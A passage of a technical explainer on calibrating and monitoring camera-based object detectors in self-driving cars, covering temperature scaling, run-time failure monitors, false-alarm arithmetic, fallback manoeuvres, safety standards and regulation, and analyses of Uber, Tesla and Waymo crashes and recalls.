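| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Car models | 4.3% | 2.4% |

Training a classifier usually minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower this error by raising p from 0.9 to 0.99. The extra confidence is not always justified on new images. Late in training, one 110-layer ResNet's probabilities on test images became worse by this measure, even as the share of images it misclassified fell from 29% to 27%.

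Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. It also worsened with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. They do not claim to have proved the cause of the overconfidence. Residual shortcuts are probably not the cause, because networks without them were also poorly calibrated.

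Temperature scaling divides every logit, or raw class score, by one number T before the softmax:

p_c = e^(z_c / T) / Σ_k e^(z_k / T)

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 94%. Dividing the logits by T = 2 lowers that to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers choose the T that gives the most accurate probabilities on labelled images held back from training. Choosing it takes less than a second once they have the logits.

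### When conditions change

The correction depends on the held-back images resembling what the car will encounter. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the temperature corrects a network that is too certain or too uncertain on average. A temperature that is right for clear days leaves the network overconfident if its accuracy collapses in fog.

Ovadia and colleagues tested the calibration of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling worked well for mild damage, but its calibration error rose sharply with stronger damage. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, performed best as the damage increased. On CIFAR-10, five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensemble's advantage did not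 come only from having more parameters.

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on driving data with PETR, the multi-camera detector. They fitted each correction on part of the nuScenes validation set and tested it on the rest. They also tested the detector on corrupted images and, in a separate experiment, trained it on data from Boston and tested it on data from Singapore. The table gives the detection version of ECE, averaged over the object classes.

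| Correction | Clean images | Corrupted images | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Temperature for each class | 5.3% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Isotonic regression with an unfamiliarity score | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the precision observed at that score, using a step function that never decreases. The method in the last row also uses how closely the detector's internal features resemble those of correct detections in training. This clearly helped in the new city but only slightly on corrupted images. Calculating the unfamiliarity score took 0.6 to 9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, depending on the method.

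Ensembles did worse here than expected from the ImageNet results. On clean images, an ensemble of six detectors had a calibration error of 9.1% and an mAP of 0.332, compared with 8.6% and 0.383 for the uncorrected detector. Dropout sampling, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, had a calibration error of 9.5% and an mAP of 0.369. Both methods require grouping boxes from different runs by object, and Beemelmanns and colleagues found that this step merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. A classifier avoids this problem because it gives one answer per image.

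Calibration also matters for position because the Kalman filter's gain K depends on the detector's uncertainty. For a single position, K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the filter's prediction and R is the variance of the detection. Suppose P is 1 square metre and R is really 4, so K should be 0.2. If the detector reports a variance of 0.25, K becomes 0.8, and a detection 2 metres from the predicted position moves the estimate by 1.6 metres instead of 0.4. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) recommends temperature scaling over isotonic regression for box positions because it preserves the bell-shaped distribution that a Kalman filter assumes.

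### Choosing a threshold for the conditions

If confidence is calibrated, engineers can set the detection threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose they would accept λ false alarms to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box with probability p of being real has an expected cost of 1 − p, and discarding it has an expected cost of λp. Keeping it is at least as good when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

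With λ = 9, the car keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. If the true probability in fog is 20% but the detector reports 5%, the car wrongly discards the box.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tested YOLOv8x with a threshold meant to limit missed objects to 20%. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a planner to use the detections directly. At night, better images or another sensor would have helped more than a new threshold.

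### What different monitors catch

A run-time monitor is a separate check on the recogniser while the car is driving. The main kinds of monitor fail in different circumstances, so a car can benefit from several kinds. The unfamiliarity scores used to find unknown objects can also serve as monitors.

| Monitor | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Doubtful boxes | Objects with no box | Almost none |
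| Ensemble or dropout sampling | Images on which the networks disagree | Errors that all the networks share | One full run per network or sample |
| Learned failure predictor | Conditions like those of recorded failures | New kinds of failure | Under 1 millisecond in one design, plus labelled failures |
| Blockage or visibility detector | Dead, dirty or fogged cameras | Errors on clear images | Little computing time |
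| Consistency over time | Tracks that vanish or jump | Objects never detected, and constant errors | Little computing time, some delay |
| Disagreement between sensors or with a map | Objects that another sensor detects | Faults that affect every sensor, and map errors | Extra sensors or an up-to-date map |

A learned failure predictor uses the detector's internal features to estimate whether the detector has made a mistake. The monitor in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) averages the feature maps from each of the four stages of a ResNet-50. A small transformer then combines the four results and predicts whether the detector has missed at least one object in the frame. The detector stays unchanged.

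Keser and Knoll tested two detectors with this backbone, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR, on BDD100K and on KITTI, a German driving dataset. They compared their monitor with one that uses only the detector's confidence scores.

| Detector and data | AUROC, confidence only | AUROC, their monitor | Error frames missed, confidence only | Error frames missed, their monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
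| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.842 | 31.3% | 19.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.716 | 16.5% | 3.1% |
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.912 | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.805 | 41.9% | 13.2% |

The monitor failed to flag only 3.1% of the error frames, but its AUROC of 0.716 implies many false alarms. If its ROC curve rises steeply and then flattens, as is usual, the monitor must have flagged more than half of the frames without an error. The label also counts misses that would not affect the plan, so an engineer could retrain the monitor to predict only misses that would affect it.

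In the doctoral thesis *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) trained a monitor on recorded disengagements, in which the automated system had to hand control to a person. Using camera images alone, the monitor classified 85.1% of cases correctly. Adding the car's motion and planned paths raised this to 89.1%. Seven seconds before a disengagement, the combined monitor still predicted over 86% of failures, with a false-positive rate just under 15%. At one judgement every ten seconds, that rate would produce about 54 false alarms in an hour of normal driving.

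A blockage detector can identify a dead camera from missing frames, and dirt from a patch of the image that stays the same while the car moves. Fog lowers contrast, especially far away, which a detector can also measure. But these detectors measure the image, and the motion-blur results on RoboBEV showed that visible change is a poor guide to lost accuracy. A more direct check records the greatest distance at which the camera detects vehicles that radar or lidar confirms. Tesla's degradation warning, covered in the next section, is another check of this kind.

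A consistency check can raise an alarm when a tracked cyclist 20 metres ahead disappears without leaving the view or passing behind anything, but it cannot help if the detector never found the cyclist. *TRIM* (2026) applies the idea to a lidar detector's internal features. On nuScenes, a monitor that used several frames distinguished failures from normal operation better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one.

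Comparing sensors can reveal an object that every camera detector misses. The software must then determine which sensor is wrong. A lidar return with no matching camera detection could be a pedestrian in dark clothing or spray from a lorry. Radar measures speed directly and works in fog, but it locates objects less precisely and can report a metal bridge as an obstacle. A map can confirm a permanent stop sign but not a temporary one.

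Kuhn also used failure prediction to weight the sensors in a multi-sensor detector. A separate monitor for each sensor estimated the chance that that sensor's input would work, and the detector gave more weight to sensors with higher estimates. This improved the detector's performance by 4.6%. It might also reduce the harm from dark images, which made BEVFusion less accurate than lidar alone.

### How false alarms add up

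A car that processes 20 frames a second processes 72,000 an hour, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame raises 72 false alarms an hour. If the car braked for each one, it would be unusable and probably dangerous to the traffic behind.

Requiring three alarms in a row helps much less than it would if false alarms were independent, because false alarms tend to come in runs, as missed detections do. If they were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 14,000 hours. But if each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 72 false alarms an hour come in about seven runs averaging ten frames each, and roughly six of those runs last at least three frames. Even requiring a full second of alarms leaves about one false alarm an hour.

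Waiting also delays the response to real failures, and a car at 35 mph travels 16 metres in one second. A rule that requires 20 alarms in a row can also miss failures. If the monitor detects a real failure in 90% of frames, independently from frame to frame, the chance of 20 alarms in a row is only 12%. Requiring 15 alarms in any 20 frames raises the chance to 99%. Engineers therefore have to measure runs of alarms in recorded drives.

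Even one false alarm an hour from a monitor is a lot if real failures are rare. If a real failure occurs once every ten hours and the monitor catches all of them, only one alarm in 11 is real. The car can still slow down slightly in response to such alarms, but it can't rely on them to stop in a motorway lane.

### What the car can do

The table gives the time and distance each response needs at 35 mph, assuming gentle braking at 2 m/s² and a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s².

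| Response | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Move half a metre further from an object | 1.4 s | 22 m |
| Slow to 25 mph | 2.2 s | 30 m |
| Stop in the lane | 7.8 s | 61 m |
| Give a driver ten seconds to take over | 10 s | 156 m |

Slowing helps when the detector still works at short range. The car should be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects obstacles. If fog reduces that distance to 25 metres, the highest safe speed is about 25 mph, assuming the car brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared and detection and braking delays total half a second. A car travelling at 35 mph covers 30 metres while slowing gently to that speed. The monitor therefore has to respond as visibility begins to fall, before the detector starts missing nearby objects.

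Leaving a wider margin around an object helps when its position is uncertain. If the sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, an extra 0.6 metres covers about 95% of errors, provided they follow a bell curve centred on zero. On a narrow street, this may leave no room to pass, so the car has to slow or wait. A wider margin doesn't help if the detector has missed the object.

A minimal-risk stop brings the car to rest where the remaining danger is as low as the situation allows. The hard shoulder is usually better than a traffic lane, but reaching it may require a lane change, which depends on the recognition that has just failed. Stopping in the lane is simpler but risks a collision from behind. From 70 mph, braking gently to a stop takes 16 seconds and 245 metres.

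The car also needs a path to follow while it stops. Autoware's trajectories usually cover ten seconds, so the car can store a path for the whole 7.8-second stop while the images are still good. A stored path does not change if a child steps out during the stop, so the car still needs a working sensor that can trigger harder braking.

Handing over to a driver takes the longest. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, normally allows the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Kuhn's seven-second warning would be too short to give the driver that much time. A handover suits problems the car can predict, such as the end of a mapped area. When a camera fails suddenly, the car has to control itself until the driver is ready, and a car without a driver always needs its own fallback.

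### What developers have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. For example, a developer might argue that fog will not cause the car to hit a pedestrian. The evidence would have to cover the detector's range in real fog, the monitor's delay, the car's resulting speed and its stopping distance on a wet road. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, the developer would need to test it on about 300 independent failures and find no misses. Hundreds of frames from one foggy drive would not meet this requirement because they are not independent.

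Three industry documents cover different parts of this argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in low sun. The developer has to identify the conditions that trigger such errors, test the system under them, look for unknown triggering conditions and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals more specifically with AI in road vehicles. For a recogniser, it covers setting safety requirements, showing that the training and test data suit the intended roads, and checking performance after release. Keser and Knoll cite it as one of the documents that call for run-time monitoring. ISO normally reviews a publicly available specification (PAS) within three years, so a decision on this one's future is due by late 2027.

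UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, including perception, machine learning and fallback. It does not set a minimum detection score. These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A developer should check for newer editions before citing them.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, covers the approval of vehicles including cars, buses and lorries. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, records late changes to the regulation's requirements for fallback and data recording.

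The other text is a global technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case for the entire driving task. They must also monitor and report on their vehicles after release. A recognition score alone would not meet these requirements because it does not cover the planner, the fallback or the rest of the car.

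Both drafts depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria, according to a forum report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation sets no single performance threshold. Developers can therefore choose tests that suit their own system, but the outcome depends on how well the assessor examines the evidence.

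The rules are technology neutral, according to an expert comment in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), so they have no special provisions for a ResNet. They do not cover driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A developer has to check whether Regulation 185 is in force where the car will drive. The global technical regulation binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law.

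## Locating the fault after a crash or recall

After a crash or a recall, engineers work through the stack to find the part whose output first went wrong. People outside the company usually have only the official records, which rarely name the recognition network. The cases below therefore show how driving systems fail, but none shows that a ResNet caused the failure.

### Reading the official record

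Two US agencies publish many of the most useful records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, and its investigations often start with a preliminary evaluation. They may move on to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall.

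The manufacturer writes the recall report it submits to NHTSA, so the report reflects the company's own analysis of the defect. Database categories are even less help in finding a fault. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a listing built from government data, puts all six recalls by the driverless taxi company Waymo under "Electrical System", although some were for cars driving into floods and past school buses.

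An engineer can work through a record in four steps:

1. List the events with their times, counting back from the impact.
2. Compare the output of each stage (recognition, tracking, prediction, planning and control) with what was really happening.
3. Where an output was wrong, calculate whether the car could still have avoided the crash if it had been right at that moment.
4. If the logs are available, replace the wrong output with the correct one and rerun the later stages.

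If the car stops in the rerun, correcting that output would have been enough to prevent the crash. Other corrections might also have been enough, so a crash can have several faults worth fixing. Usually only the manufacturer has the logs for the last step.

### Tempe: detected early, tracked badly

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its experimental driving system to a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

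The timeline below combines NTSB findings reported by Bus & Motorcoach News and Smart Cities Dive with the account in *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash. The distances assume a constant 40 mph, the car's speed shortly before impact.

| Time before impact | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 100 m | The system detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | 100 to 27 m | Her class keeps changing, and the tracker discards her history each time |
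| 1.5 s | 27 m | She is partly in the car's lane; the system treats her as stationary and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 21 m | The system recognises that a collision is imminent |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | It alerts the operator that it has begun a controlled slowdown |

The system detected Herzberg about 100 metres away, which was early enough to stop, since a car braking from 40 mph at 6 metres per second squared stops in 27 metres. But the NTSB found that the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive includes "pedestrian" among the system's changing labels for her, which is hard to reconcile with that finding, so the NTSB's own timeline is the better source for the sequence of labels.

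Each time the system changed its label for Herzberg, it erased her position history, so the prediction stage could not tell that she was moving into the car's path. To separate the labelling errors from the loss of history, an engineer could rerun the prediction stage with the same labels but with her position history intact. If it then predicted that she would cross, the tracker's reset rule would be the fault to fix first. If it still treated her as stationary, the labels or the prediction rules would need attention.

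Braking was a separate problem. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because both behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*. Immediate hard braking 1.5 seconds before impact would just about have stopped the car, and at 1.2 seconds it would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. Instead, the car slowed gradually and hit her at close to 40 mph. The erratic behaviour probably came from false detections. If so, an earlier recognition problem had led the developers to remove a protection against missed pedestrians.

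The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. She was the last protection to fail, but an engineer still has to find out why the software needed her to intervene. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The unit testing the cars also had no formal safety plan.

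Uber changed its software extensively and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At 40 mph, the car would have been more than 70 metres away, with ample room to stop. But this was the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied. Showing that the fix worked more generally would require tests with other pedestrians, speeds and crossing places, and a count of any new false alarms.

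### Tesla: poor visibility and late warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires the driver to be ready to take over. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system. This system is meant to identify when glare, fog or dust has made the cameras unreliable and warn the driver in time.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, including one on 28 November 2023 in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By the time NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had linked the problem to nine crashes, which had caused one death and one recorded injury. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

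In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had warned the driver only immediately before impact. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes additional crashes, found in Tesla's replies, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The wording does not establish that FSD lost or missed a vehicle ahead in all nine crashes, and the person killed in 2023 was a pedestrian.

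The findings therefore point to two parts of the system, the recogniser that lost or missed a vehicle and the monitor that should have detected the poor visibility. The defect that NHTSA alleges covers only the monitor and the warning. That makes sense for a supervised system, because a timely warning can give the driver a chance to avoid a vehicle that the recogniser has missed. However, glare or fog can impair both parts at once, since both depend on the cameras.

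A warning can also come too late to help. A car travelling at 60 mph towards a stationary lorry needs 87 metres to stop if the driver takes one second to react and the car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The warning must therefore come at least 3.2 seconds before the car would reach the lorry at its current speed. A warning one second before impact would leave no time to brake.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, requires Tesla to report how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to warn the driver and disengage FSD. A long delay before recognition would suggest a fault in the monitor that detects obstructions. If the monitor recognised fog promptly but the driver received no useful alert, the fault would lie in the warning rules or the display.

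The request also covers a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which might make even a prompt alert easier to overlook. NHTSA asks for any studies of how the change affected drivers. It also asks whether efforts to reduce false braking made the system miss more real hazards. NHTSA has not concluded that either change caused a crash.

Tesla says newer software greatly reduces the problem. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated degradation from glare. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has written that FSD can operate in all conditions, and the company has claimed that FSD can drive in a whiteout. Tesla also tells drivers on its website that they must actively supervise the system.

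Tesla found in its own analysis that an update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It did not find that the update would have prevented those three, and by this estimate the other six would have happened much as before. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not compare crash rates before and after.

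The count of nine may be too low. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A crash rate based on Tesla's reports could therefore rise or fall if the company changed how it finds crashes.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply to the July request and to say whether it intended to file a recall for any of its changes and, if not, why. The investigation was still open at that point, and no later decision appears to have been made public by November. It remains unsettled whether Tesla's changes have solved the problem.

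### Waymo: detecting water and driving on

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and continued. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio during severe weather. Waymo decided on a recall four days later and submitted a report covering 3,791 vehicles to the regulator on 6 May.

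NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a car that may slow but not stop after detecting possible deep water on faster roads. Because the car has already detected the water, a better water detector alone would not have fixed this case. The most direct explanation is a planning rule that called for the car to slow down for such water but not to stop.

The report does not rule out a recognition problem, however. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. A camera can show the surface of the water without showing how deep it is. If the planner received an estimate that the water was shallow, the estimate may have been wrong even though the water was detected correctly. If it received a warning that the depth was unknown, it needed a safer rule for water of unknown depth. An engineer would have to examine the planner's input to tell which of these happened.

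As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps the same day and restricted service where weather made flooding on fast roads more likely. These measures reduce the number of floods the cars meet but do not change how the cars respond to them. They can still fail if a road floods before the restrictions take effect. On 11 May, NHTSA (2026) wrote that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to submit an amended report describing it. The records do not show whether the interim measures prevented further cases.

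Another Waymo recall concerned cars entering motorway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. An engineer has to sort the incidents by cause before choosing a remedy, because retraining the detector will not help when the car recognised the zone and entered it anyway.

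A car can also detect a hazard correctly but too late to avoid a crash because it is going too fast for the street. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

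The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at about 16 mph, because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

This relies on Waymo's figures, but it shows why an investigator should examine the planned speed as well as the detector. Waymo defends the car's performance with a model-based estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating, among other things, how the car should behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

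### Waymo: seeing a vehicle and predicting it wrongly

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed two collisions with the same pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's cars detected the pickup but predicted its motion wrongly, which the company attributed to the mismatch between the two vehicles' directions. A towed pickup can move in a different direction from the one it faces, so even an accurate bounding box could lead to a wrong predicted path. Waymo updated its software to correct the prediction, but the recall alone does not show how well the new software handles other unusual towing arrangements.

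The prediction fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall was less direct. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for these buses, but sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its lights and folded in its arm.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly register itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way.

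The detector may have worked perfectly in these incidents, since the car had already responded to the bus. After detection, the prediction stage wrongly indicated that the car was in the way, and the planner prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the stop arm. Correcting either mistake could have kept the car stationary.

Waymo's update changed the priority so that a car should stay stopped for the bus even if it calculates that it is blocking another vehicle. This is a sensible choice because it also protects against future prediction errors of the same kind. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

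### Checking whether the school-bus remedy worked

Cars continued to pass school buses after the update. The Austin school district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, some of them after the update, as Blad reports. The NTSB opened an investigation that includes incidents on 12 and 14 January. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

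The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) lists the query as RQ26006, opened on 6 November. This public register of robot incidents links only to press reports for the case, so the details still need to be confirmed by looking up the query number on NHTSA's own site. The original document should also give the number of incidents NHTSA counted, which the press reports do not include.

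Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes NHTSA as finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The remedy therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release ran for about 13 weeks before the update was complete, and about 50 more weeks passed before the query opened. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would fall after the remedy, but the weekly rate would have dropped by more than half.

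Even a weekly rate is a rough measure, because schools close for holidays and the number of taxis changes. A fair comparison divides the incidents by the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. Waymo's chief safety officer has said this happens thousands of times a week. Even one failure in 1,000 would then mean several violations a week.

Waymo replied to the query that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but some events don't lead to a citation, including the first one that Waymo linked to the original fault, on 22 September 2025. Video from the buses would be better evidence, provided the same buses had cameras before and after the update.

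The later incidents may also have a different cause from the one in the recall report. Waymo found the prediction fault while investigating an increased rate of cars passing buses, so there were probably some violations before the August release. Atlanta's schools start their count in May 2025. An update that completely removed the August fault might not have fixed whatever caused the earlier violations.

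An investigator can distinguish a failed remedy from a second fault by separating cars that stopped and then set off from cars that never stopped. A car that never stopped may have failed to recognise the lights or the stop arm, or its planner may have applied the wrong rule. For a car that stopped and then set off, the logs should show whether it again calculated that it was blocking another vehicle. If it did, the new priority rule failed or did not cover that situation; otherwise, the recall addressed a different problem.

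The same caution applies when a regulator closes a case. NHTSA considered two recalls, Waymo's data analysis and the company's communication when it closed an earlier Waymo investigation, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. One recall covered 1,212 vehicles that might not detect or avoid barriers such as chains and gates. The other covered 672 vehicles after a taxi hit a utility pole. The closure shows that NHTSA saw no need for further action, but an engineer still needs test results or incident rates to know whether the cars now avoid chains.

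### Choosing which part to examine first

| What the record shows | Examine first | Useful check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object never appears in the detections, or appears too late | Recogniser and sensors | Rerun the detector on the recorded images and compare it with other sensors | Some Tesla crashes |
| The object is detected, but its class and history keep changing | Tracker | Keep the history and rerun the prediction | Tempe |
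| The object's position is right, but its predicted motion or intention is wrong | Prediction | Insert the true motion or intention and rerun the planner | Towed pickup, school buses |
| The hazard is detected, but the car continues | Planner, and any missing detail such as depth | Check exactly what the planner received | Flooded road |
| The system recognises an imminent collision, but braking is weak or late | Emergency braking and control | Compare the braking needed, commanded and achieved | Tempe |
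| The images are poor, and the warning is late or absent | Monitor and driver alert | Time each step from the loss of visibility to the warning | Tesla |
| Similar incidents continue after an update | Remedy, then a possible second fault | Compare rates per encounter and sort the new incidents by cause | School buses |
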